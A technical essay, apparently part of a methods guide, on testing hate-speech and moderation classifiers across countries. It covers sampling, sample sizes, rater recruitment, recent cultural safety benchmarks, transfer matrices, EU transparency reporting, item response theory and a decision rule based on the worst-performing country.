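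The threshold is the easiest of these to overlook. If a developer tries several thresholds on Pakistani posts, keeps the best and reports recall on the same posts, the reported recall will be too high. Putting examples from a test country in a large language model's instructions causes the same problem. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated judge whose instructions include 70 worked examples from Singapore, South Korea and India, so those three countries could not serve as held-out tests of that judge.

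A held-out country is never completely new to the model. The base model's training data will include some Pakistani text from the web, and British newspapers write about Pakistan. Posts can also spread between countries, so the tester should remove near-copies of training items from the test set and keep all episodes of a podcast on the same side of the split. The test measures how well the adapted model does in a country for which nobody collected data specifically, as is the case for most countries where a global platform operates.

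With ten countries, a developer can train ten versions of the model, each without data from a different country, and test each version on the country left out of its training. This gives a held-out result for every country but takes ten times as much training. For small models like BERT, the labels will probably cost far more than the extra training.

### Random posts and flagged posts

Testing only on flagged posts, as Chan and colleagues did, hides the violations that the screening missed and makes precision look too high.

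A classifier might catch 80% of harmful posts and wrongly flag 2% of acceptable ones. In a test set of 10,000 posts, half of them harmful, it would catch 4,000 and wrongly flag 100, so its precision (the share of flagged posts that are harmful) would be about 98%. In 10,000 random posts, 1% of them harmful, it would catch 80 and wrongly flag 198, so its precision would be about 29%.

To calculate the second figure from the first test, the tester would need to know the true share of harmful posts, which is usually unknown until someone labels a random sample. The 2% could change too, since the acceptable posts in a flagged sample are probably harder to classify than ordinary ones. A test therefore needs random posts from each country as well as flagged ones.

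### How many posts to label

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a classifier that catches 80% of harmful posts in Britain catches only 70% in Ghana. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of harmful posts needed in each country:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Smaller gaps require many more posts. Telling 80% from 75% takes about 1,090 harmful posts in each country.

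If 1% of posts are harmful, a tester needs about 29,000 random posts to find 290 harmful ones. At the rates in Tonneau and colleagues' one-day Twitter samples, finding 290 hateful tweets would take about 17,000 random tweets from India (1.7% hateful) and 181,000 from Kenya (0.16%). Many posts by the same author, or many passages from one podcast, provide less information than the same number of independent posts, so the tester should limit how many come from each source.

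Weighted sampling can reduce the amount of labelling needed. The tester labels a larger share of the posts that look suspicious, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose a country has a million posts, 10,000 of them harmful. Screening picks out 50,000 suspect posts, which include 9,500 of the harmful ones. The tester labels 3,500 random posts from the suspect group and 6,500 from the other 950,000. Each labelled suspect post represents about 14 posts, and each of the others about 146. To estimate recall, the tester divides the total weight of the labelled harmful posts that the classifier caught by the total weight of all the labelled harmful posts.

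If the classifier catches 83% of the harmful posts in the suspect group and 20% of those outside it, its overall recall is 80%. These 10,000 labels would give an estimate of that recall about as precise as 29,000 labels on posts chosen at random.

The saving depends on good screening. If the suspect group contained only 80% of the harmful posts, and the classifier again caught 20% of the rest, the tester would need about 24,000 labels even with the best split between the two groups. Judging by the same Twitter samples, a single classifier is probably not a good enough screen. Combining several models with user reports and lists of local insults should do better. The model under test should not be the only screen, because the tester needs to find the posts it misses.

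The tester can't skip labeling posts outside the suspect group. Only three or four of the 6,500 would be harmful, but each would move the estimated recall by about a point. Rater mistakes would distort the estimate even more. If raters wrongly marked 1% of these posts as harmful, the 65 false cases would be scaled up to about 9,500 harmful posts that don't exist. The classifier would seem to miss most of them, so its estimated recall would be close to half its true value. More than one person should therefore check any post outside the suspect group before the tester counts it as harmful.

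### Recruiting raters

A post needs more raters when people are more divided about it. If 80% of a country's people object to a post, a majority of five random raters will object 94% of the time. If 60% object, that falls to 68%, and using 25 raters raises it only to 85%. Five is a reasonable number for most posts. The tester can send the closest cases to more people, and should keep every rater's answer so that a three-to-two vote doesn't look like a unanimous one.

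The number of raters matters as much as the number of labels per post. If the same five people label everything, a test for Ghana measures only agreement with those five. Recruiting 50 or 100 people and giving each a small share of the posts is better. They should live in the country, and the tester should set quotas for region, first language, religion, ethnicity, age, gender and education. A pool recruited only through an online work platform will have too many young, educated people who are comfortable in English, which repeats psychology's reliance on undergraduates. The tester should also recruit the same way in every country, which Lee and colleagues did not do in their five-country comparison.

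Pluralis, a set of prompts that Parrish and colleagues built for testing chatbots in six Asian countries, shows what goes wrong without quotas. In India, all eight raters for Hindi and Tamil were Hindu, although religious insensitivity was a more common reason for concern in the Indian prompts than in those from other countries. The 15 raters in Singapore spoke Malay or Tamil, and none came from the Chinese community, the country's largest. Yet one of the paper's main examples is the Chinese taboo against giving someone a clock, which exists because the phrase sounds like attending a funeral.

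High agreement among raters does not show that the pool is good. In Bangladesh, three volunteers agreed almost perfectly on Pluralis, with scores of 0.91 or more on a scale where 1 is full agreement, but they had trained together and may have resembled one another. Agreement among South Korean raters was above 0.9 on English prompts and about 0.5 on Korean ones. Paid raters recruited by a company handled the English prompts, while nine of the paper's co-authors, eight of them graduate students, handled the Korean ones. The gap could therefore come from the language, the people or both.

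Quotas require personal information about raters, which some teams prefer not to hold. The Bangladeshi and Taiwanese partners collected no detailed demographics, and in Bangladesh one reason was that the data could have identified members of such a small group. A larger pool reduces this risk, since a rater's religion and home region are less likely to identify them among 100 people than among three.

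Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) report in *CuBEs* that their final round of human labelling cost $3,022.50, or about $1.60 for each of 1,860 labels. At that rate, five labels per post would cost about $236,000 per country for 29,000 posts, or about $81,000 for the weighted sample of 10,000. Their raters read short dialogues, so single posts would probably cost less to label.

### Shared posts and two kinds of label

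Testing on local posts measures how well a classifier handles what people in a country write. Its errors there may come from unfamiliar text or from local raters judging the same content differently. To separate these causes, raters from every country should also judge a shared set of posts.

The shared set should have fewer posts than the local set and more raters per post, because it takes about 40 raters from each country to establish that 70% of people in one and 40% in another object to the same post. The shared set could have perhaps 300 posts, each with 40 judgements per country, while the local set has thousands of posts with about five judgements each. The shared set should include equal numbers of posts from every test country. If all the posts were American, the test would show how Ghanaians react to American arguments, which may be milder than their reactions to arguments about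 Ghana.

Countries that share a language are easiest to compare. For others, translators need to preserve how rude a post is as well as what it means. Parrish and colleagues used only human translators for this reason, and wrote honorific and casual versions of their Korean prompts because the level of politeness can change how offensive a sentence sounds. If an insult is translated neutrally, raters in two countries might appear to disagree when they had read posts that differed in rudeness.

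For each post, the tester should record separately whether it breaks the platform's policy and whether it would offend people locally. These can differ, since some platform rules have left out caste insults, while a post that shares a film illegally breaks a rule but offends hardly anyone. With only one label, some raters who think the policy is too lenient will apply it as written and others will correct for it.

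Moderators who know the rules should answer the first of the two questions, because applying a policy takes training. Ordinary residents can answer the second, but the wording must be the same in every country, because the same person may answer "Does this offend you?" and "Would this offend most people here?" differently. Raters should also be able to say that they don't understand a post, as they could in D3, so that guesses don't count as opinions.

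Pluralis comes closest to this arrangement. Its raters judged each chatbot response for safety and cultural appropriateness, scoring severity separately for each. Encouraging someone to give a clock, for example, is safe but culturally inappropriate. However, raters were told to consider the law and social context of their own country, so the safety label does not reflect a single global policy. In Taiwan, for example, a response that recommended a pit bull as a pet received the most severe safety rating. A tester who wants to compare countries on one policy would need to record local law as a third label.

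### What three recent test sets offer

Three projects from 2026 provide test material that accounts for country. Pluralis pairs a short question such as "Should I eat this?" with a picture. CuBEs consists of short dialogues, each adapted to one country, about behaviours such as political bias and encouraging a user's delusions. The cultural part of *XL-SafetyBench* hides a local taboo in an ordinary request, such as a plan that involves throwing away bread in Turkey.

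| | Pluralis | CuBEs | *XL-SafetyBench*, cultural part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2026 | October 2026 | May 2026 |
| Countries | 6, all in Asia | 12 | 10 |
| Raters per country | India 12, Singapore 15, South Korea 18, Pakistan 3, Bangladesh 3, Taiwan not stated | 5 | 2 |
| People judging each item | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Shared set for all countries | No | No | No |
| Random sample of real content | No | No | No |

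All three test chatbot responses, not moderation classifiers. They also contain only items written to be difficult, so they can't show how common harmful content is or how often a classifier would flag harmless posts.

Tests reveal less about disagreement between countries when raters don't all judge the same items. Ayad and colleagues asked raters in 12 countries 11 questions about what counts as bad behaviour, such as whether presenting both sides always makes an answer balanced. Each country's raters saw their own versions of the dialogues, which a language model had written along with a justification for each possible answer. The majority gave the same answer in all 12 countries on only one question. Ayad and colleagues take this as evidence that cultures judge the behaviour differently, but a Nigerian dialogue may have shown a clearer case of bias than the German one. Raters within a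 country also often disagreed, with agreement ranging from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria, so five different raters could easily have produced a different majority.

*XL-SafetyBench* has the smallest and most selective annotator pools, with two people per country and 20 in total. All had lived in their country for at least 15 years and had a degree and relevant expertise, and half were co-authors of the paper. They are well placed to spot factual mistakes about local customs, but are a poor sample for estimating who would be offended. The benchmark also pairs each country with only one language, so a low score for India could reflect the model's Hindi rather than its knowledge of India. The paper proposes a future comparison of Spain, Mexico and Argentina, which would remove that problem because all three share Spanish.

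These projects also use language models as automated judges, and their own checks show why a tester shouldn't let such a judge label the test data. Ayad and colleagues compared four models with the majority view of each country's raters. Gemini 3 Flash, which they chose for the main study, matched the majority 67.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well on a measure that gives credit for near misses. Noise in the human majorities explains part of the shortfall, and the models agreed best with raters in countries where raters agreed with one another. But the models' answers also varied less between countries than the raters' did. A test labeled by a judge with that tendency would therefore underestimate the differences between countries.

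The judge for Pluralis combined several models and still missed 61% to 68% of the violations that people found in the better-behaved chatbots' responses. GPT-5.2 did better in *XL-SafetyBench*, where it agreed with human annotators on 87.6% of 350 responses, though there was only one annotator in each of seven countries. Its task was easier because it only had to decide whether a response showed awareness of a known taboo. Newer models may do better on all these tasks, but a tester would need local human labels to find out.

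Parts of all three could still save a tester some work. The tester could use the 20 taboos per country in *XL-SafetyBench* as topics to look for when screening for suspect posts. The tester could also use the responses that people labelled for Pluralis to test a guard model that checks chatbots' answers, at least in the countries with larger pools. For podcasts or social media posts, the tester would still have to collect the content and hire the raters.

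## Analysing the results and deciding where a model may be used

A tester with labelled posts from several countries can arrange the models' scores in a transfer matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each test set. The matrix shows whether models do better on content from the country they were trained on. To decide where a platform may use a model, the tester also needs results from held-out countries and the error rates at the threshold the platform will apply.

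### Home advantage

In this invented example, two models are tested in two countries, and the scores are AUROCs:

| | Tested in country A | Tested in country B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The home advantage is the average score at home minus the average score away:

(0.90 + 0.82 − 0.80 − 0.84) / 2 = 0.04

Ecologists use the same measure when they move plants or animals between sites to see whether each population does best where it came from. *A practical guide to measuring local adaptation* (Blanquart, Kaltz and colleagues, 2013) compares it with two simpler ones. The first compares each population's results at home and away. The difference is 0.10 for model A and −0.02 for model B, but both figures are distorted because country A is easier for both models. The second compares the local population with outsiders at the same site. That gives 0.06 in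 country A and 0.02 in country B, but a model that is better everywhere will also lead at home. Both pairs of figures average 0.04, because averaging cancels the difference in difficulty between the countries and the difference in overall quality between the models.

A model that scores highest on content from its own country may simply be the better model overall. If model A led model B by 0.06 in country A and also scored 0.86 to model B's 0.80 in country B, its lead would be the same in both countries and the home advantage would be zero. The American podcast model had the highest score on American content, but it also beat the Canadian model on Canadian content.

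Differences in overall model strength cancel out only if every model has a home test set. Chan and colleagues had ten models and four test sets, so six models had only away scores. If those six are weaker everywhere, including them lowers the away average and inflates the estimated home advantage. The tester should use only the four models with home test sets, or fit a regression with a term for each model, a term for each test country and a term for whether the test set is from the model's home country.

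To check whether the results could be due to chance, the tester can match models to test sets one-to-one in every possible way and count how many pairings have a higher average score than the true one, in which each model is matched to its home country. Four countries allow 24 pairings. If models had no advantage at home, the true pairing would have the highest average about once in 24 times, or 4%. With three countries, it would happen once in six times. This check therefore can't reach the usual 5% level with fewer than four countries, however many posts the tester labels.

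Scores close to 1 can also create a false home advantage. Suppose model A puts half as many pairs of posts in the wrong order as model B in both countries. Model A might score 0.90 and model B 0.80 in country A, while in country B they score 0.95 and 0.90. The formula gives a home advantage of 0.025, although model A is better by the same factor in both countries. Repeating the calculation with the logarithm of the error (1 − AUROC) removes this effect.

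The test sets also need the same labelling guidelines and the same method of choosing posts. If a different team built each country's dataset, the home advantage would partly measure how well each model fitted its own team's way of choosing and labelling posts. *Empirical Evaluation of Public HateSpeech Datasets* (2024) reports what is in effect a transfer matrix for ten datasets, with a classifier trained on each one and tested on the other nine. Scores in such comparisons often fall sharply. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review, cites a comparison of four English Twitter datasets in which F1 fell by 2 to 30 points when a model moved to a new dataset.

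Matched control models are needed to tell whether the news or the labels produced a genuine home advantage. Such an advantage also doesn't show that any of the models is good enough to use.

### Leaving out a country, then a cultural zone

Leaving one country out of training at a time gives a held-out score for each, but some of these tests are easy. Canada is an easy test for a model trained on American, British and Australian labels, because much of the training content resembles Canadian content. A harder test leaves out a whole cultural zone. To test on Ghana, for example, the developer would also remove Nigeria, Pakistan and the rest of the African-Islamic zone. If the score for Ghana is 0.84 when only Ghana is left out but 0.76 when the whole zone is, the model had been relying on data from similar countries, and 0.76 is the better estimate of how it would perform in a zone that supplied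 no data.

Removing a zone also shrinks the training set, which could lower the score for reasons unrelated to culture. The developer can check for this by training another version with the same number of labels removed at random from other zones.

A held-out score needs something to compare it with, because 0.76 might only mean that Ghanaian posts are hard to classify. Two other models tested on the same posts would help, as in this invented example:

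| Model | AUROC in Ghana |
|---|---|
| Trained without the zone | 0.76 |
| General-purpose language model, given the platform's rules | 0.81 |
| Trained without the zone, then given 300 Ghanaian labels | 0.85 |

The posts here are not especially hard to classify. The platform would do better with the general model, and better still if it paid for a few hundred local labels. If all three models scored about 0.76, unclear posts or disagreement among raters would be more likely explanations.

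The 300 labels must come from posts outside the test set and should include many suspect posts, since a random sample of that size would contain very few harmful ones.

### The number of countries is the sample size

For claims about new countries, the sample size is the number of countries tested, not the number of posts. A million labelled posts from four countries would give hardly any information about a fifth, although the scores for those four would be very precise.

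Suppose the model would fail in a share *p* of all countries, and the tester draws *n* countries at random. The chance that none of them shows a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Countries tested, with no failures | Share of countries that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

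One failure among 12 countries raises the bound from 22% to 34%. The bound is a little lower for a platform that operates in a limited number of countries. If it operates in 60 and tests 12 without a failure, up to 11 of the 60 (18%) could still fail. These are shares of countries, not users, so the 11 might include the platform's largest market or only small ones.

The calculation assumes that every country was equally likely to be tested. Companies tend to have labels from their biggest markets, which are also where their training data came from and where the model probably works best. The four countries in the podcast study were chosen because labels existed there, so success in all four would not support even the 53% bound.

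A tester could instead pick the countries that look hardest, reasoning that a model that works in Pakistan will work in New Zealand. This is reasonable, but the tester has to know what makes a country hard for the model. Cultural distance may be a poor guide, since Perspective did about as well relative to chance on Indian and Kenyan tweets as on American ones.

The tester can combine the two approaches by dividing the countries into cultural zones or bands of cultural distance and drawing at random from each, in proportion to the number of countries in it. This guarantees some variety, and the bounds in the table still hold.

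### Equal AUROC, unequal errors

Countries with the same AUROC can have very different error rates at the same threshold. Suppose that in each country the scores for acceptable and harmful posts form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres two standard deviations apart. In country A, the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the centre for acceptable posts. All scores are half a standard deviation higher in country B than in country A, and half a standard deviation lower in country C.

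| Country | AUROC | Harmful posts missed | Acceptable posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 31% | 6.7% |
| B | 0.92 | 16% | 15.9% |
| C | 0.92 | 50% | 2.3% |

Users in country B would lose more than twice as many acceptable posts as users in country A, and half of the harmful posts in country C would stay up. Shifts like this are plausible, given that the American podcast model scored American violations higher than foreign ones. Local thresholds would fix the problem here, because raising the threshold by half a standard deviation in B and lowering it by the same amount in C would give both countries the same error rates as A. But changing the threshold can't help where the model ranks posts in the wrong order.

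The tester should report misses and false flags separately for each country and for each group that the posts target. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, found that classifiers trained on hate against some groups perform poorly on hate against others. Tonneau and colleagues found that political hate was over-represented among the tweets the best models missed in 10 of the 12 one-day Twitter samples, while religious hate was under-represented in 10.

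Countries differ in which groups people attack, so a classifier's uneven recall across kinds of hate can look like a national difference. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of religious hate and 50% of political hate in every country. Its overall recall is 82% in a country where 80% of hate is religious and the rest political, but 58% where those proportions are reversed. Because recall for each kind of hate is the same in both countries, the remedy is to add more examples of political hate, from any country.

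To measure false flags, the tester can collect acceptable posts that mention a group, such as Muslims, and count how many the model flags. Some of the false flags Tonneau and colleagues examined were tweets that quoted hateful remarks, for example to ask who had made them. Removing such posts may silence people objecting to abuse.

Results for single groups are often imprecise. If a model catches 24 of 30 hateful posts about one group, its recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 63% to 90%. The tester may need to look for extra posts about the groups most at risk in each country.

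### What the EU requires platforms to report

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online services to report publicly how accurate their automated moderation is. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break the figures down by each official language of the member states. The European Commission's reporting template, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), includes accuracy (the share of all decisions that are correct), precision and recall.

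Each item counts towards its predominant language. A German video with English subtitles counts as German if the speech breaks the rules and as English if the subtitles do. If only the images break the rules, the item counts towards no language.

The first reports in this format cover July to December 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the reports of eight social networks. They found that only Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X gave figures by language, although they write elsewhere in the paper that LinkedIn reported by country, so its case is unclear. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

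The overall figures also show why accuracy alone is uninformative:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

If YouTube's three figures all describe the same content, about 1.1% of it was in violation, and a system that flagged nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate. The recall figures may not be comparable between platforms. The template asks for recall "for automatically removed content", but recall depends on the harmful content that the system left up, and companies may have handled this problem differently.

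Figures by language can hide differences between countries. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful German posts from Germany but only 60% of those from Austria, and Germany produces ten times as many. The reported recall for German would be 87%, which would not reveal the problem in Austria. Figures for English are even harder to interpret, because people post in English across the EU, although it is an official language only in Ireland and Malta.

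Platforms must report how many users they have in each member state, but not how accurate their systems are there. Under the template, they are asked to describe how error rates vary between groups, such as demographic categories, only "where possible". Snapchat gave figures by country instead of by language, explaining that it does not generally track the language of content. These figures don't follow the Commission's format, but they are closer to what one needs to compare countries. Figures for each language within each country would be ideal, since French speakers in Belgium may differ both from Dutch speakers there and from people in France.

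The law also covers only services offered in the EU, so a platform can comply without publishing anything about its accuracy in Nigeria or India.

### Strict raters and posts that mean something different

If raters in one country mark more posts as harmful than raters in another, they may be stricter in general, or they may object to different posts. A lower threshold suits the first case but not the second. Item response theory, a set of statistical models best known from the analysis of exams, can help distinguish them. From a table of right and wrong answers, it estimates how hard each question is and how able each student is. In moderation, posts take the place of questions and raters take the place of students:

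log odds that a rater objects = how objectionable the post is − how lenient the rater is

An exam question shows differential item functioning if equally able students from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Likewise, a post shows it if equally strict raters from two countries have different chances of objecting. In this invented example, raters in country B are stricter than raters in country A, and their odds of objecting are normally 2.7 times as high:

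| Post | Object in A | Expected in B | Observed in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 80% | 92% | 92% |
| 4 | 50% | 73% | 20% |

Strictness explains the first three posts but not the fourth. A lower threshold in country B would correctly flag more posts like the second, but also more like the fourth, which most people there accept. The classifier needs local labels to tell these two kinds of post apart. To find posts like the fourth, the tester adds a term to the multilevel model for each combination of post and country. The model that Saakyan and colleagues used did not have these terms.

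Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, applied a model of this family to hate speech. They compared racial groups and not countries, but the method carries over. Their data consisted of 50,000 social media comments and 10,000 raters, who answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), which reuses the data, puts the average at about four raters per comment. The model was:

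log odds of giving a rating one step higher = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, and δ is how hard it is for a comment to score highly on the question. A comment has to be more extreme to score highly for genocide than for disrespect. The rater's term, α, is called severity, but raters with a high α give lower hate ratings, the reverse of what the name may suggest. The last term, τ, allows for some steps on the rating scale being rarer than others.

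Sachdeva and colleagues then tested whether a rater's severity changed with the group that a comment targeted, which they call differential rater functioning. They fitted the model separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people, then compared the results for the 4,276 raters who had rated both. When the target was Black rather than white, the median Black rater's odds of giving a higher hate rating were 1.42 times as high, and the median white rater's were 0.97 times as high. The typical effect was modest, since an odds ratio of 1.42 would raise a 50% chance to 59%. Raters within each group varied widely.

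A second analysis covered eight racial groups. Most groups gave higher hate ratings to comments about their own group, and the effect was statistically significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters. Ordinary measures of agreement would not have shown this pattern, because Black raters agreed with one another about as much as white raters did.

To adapt the method, a tester would replace the raters' race with their country and the targeted group with a topic, such as religion or caste. Grouping posts by topic helps because testing each post separately gives unreliable results. Among 300 shared posts, about 15 would show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance alone.

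The method also needs some posts that people in both countries judge alike, to put the two groups of raters on one scale. Explicit threats might work. Without such posts, the model can't separate two explanations for harsher ratings in one country: that people there are stricter, or that most of the posts mean something worse there. Sachdeva and colleagues dealt with this by holding the difficulty terms constant when they fitted the separate models.

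An apparent difference between countries may also come from who the raters are. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) reports that raters' patterns of answers to questions about hate speech differed by age and personality.

### A decision rule based on the worst country

Before seeing any results, the platform should set a minimum recall and a maximum share of acceptable posts it is willing to flag. No statistical method can supply these numbers. As Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue, measuring accuracy involves choices about which errors matter most and who bears the risk.

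Suppose the platform requires a recall of at least 70% and tests the model on 290 harmful posts in each of four countries:

| Country | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 84% to 91% |
| B | 80% | 75% to 84% |
| C | 72% | 67% to 77% |
| D | 58% | 52% to 63% |

Average recall is 74.5%, so the model would pass if the platform looked only at the average. But it clearly fails in country D, and the result in country C is uncertain. An average weighted by users could look even better if most users lived in country A. The platform should therefore decide by the interval for the worst country:

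| Result in the worst country | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole interval meets the minimum at the common threshold | Use the model |
| The interval includes the minimum, or the model meets it only at a different threshold | Use the model with local thresholds or human review |
| The whole interval falls short at every acceptable threshold | Do not use the model |

The limit on false flags works the same way, and the model has to meet both limits. The rule applies to any group of countries that the platform wants to treat alike. If the platform wants one setting for all four countries, the result in D, the worst of the four, determines whether it can use the model. If it treats D separately, the result in C, the worst of the remaining three, determines this for the other countries.

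For country D, the platform would first try a lower threshold. If recall on fresh posts rises above 70% without too many false flags, a local threshold is enough. If there are too many, people can check the flagged posts before the platform removes anything. The lower threshold would still be needed, because reviewers see only what the model flags and so can't raise recall on their own. The reviewers should know the country, or they may repeat the model's mistakes.

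Review can be labour-intensive. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that catching more than 80% of hateful tweets with the best public models of 2024 would have meant reading at least 19,300 tweets a day for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. The best model did not reach 50% on both precision and recall at any threshold in any of their 12 samples, so those models were unfit for automatic removal anywhere. Newer models may need less review, but a platform should estimate the workload before relying on it.

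When a model is tested in many countries, its lowest score is partly due to chance. If true recall were 80% in all of 12 countries, with 290 harmful posts tested in each, the lowest measured recall would typically be about 76%. Before concluding that the model has failed in a country, the tester should widen the confidence intervals to allow for the number of countries, here from about 4.6 points either side to 6.7. Concluding that the model has passed in every country needs no such correction, because a model that is inadequate in one country could pass overall only if chance raised its score in that country.

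The worst held-out result is the best available guide to how the model will perform in countries the platform hasn't tested. A model that succeeds in four randomly chosen countries could still fail in half of the rest, so the platform would have too little evidence to justify removing posts automatically. Until the platform has results from a country, it could use the model there only to choose posts for review by moderators who know the country.

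A model that fails the rule may still be better than no model, for example for ranking user reports by urgency. The platform should compare it with what it would otherwise use, whether that is a general language model, user reports or more moderators.

The platform also needs to revisit the decision as slang, politics and its own rules change. Labelling a fresh random sample in every country is costly, so a platform might first look for warning signs it can detect without labels. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) describes one such method and applies it to Perspective's scores for 73 million tweets from seven countries, including Ghana, Jamaica and the Philippines. A platform can use this kind of check to help choose where to collect labels next, but not to measure recall.
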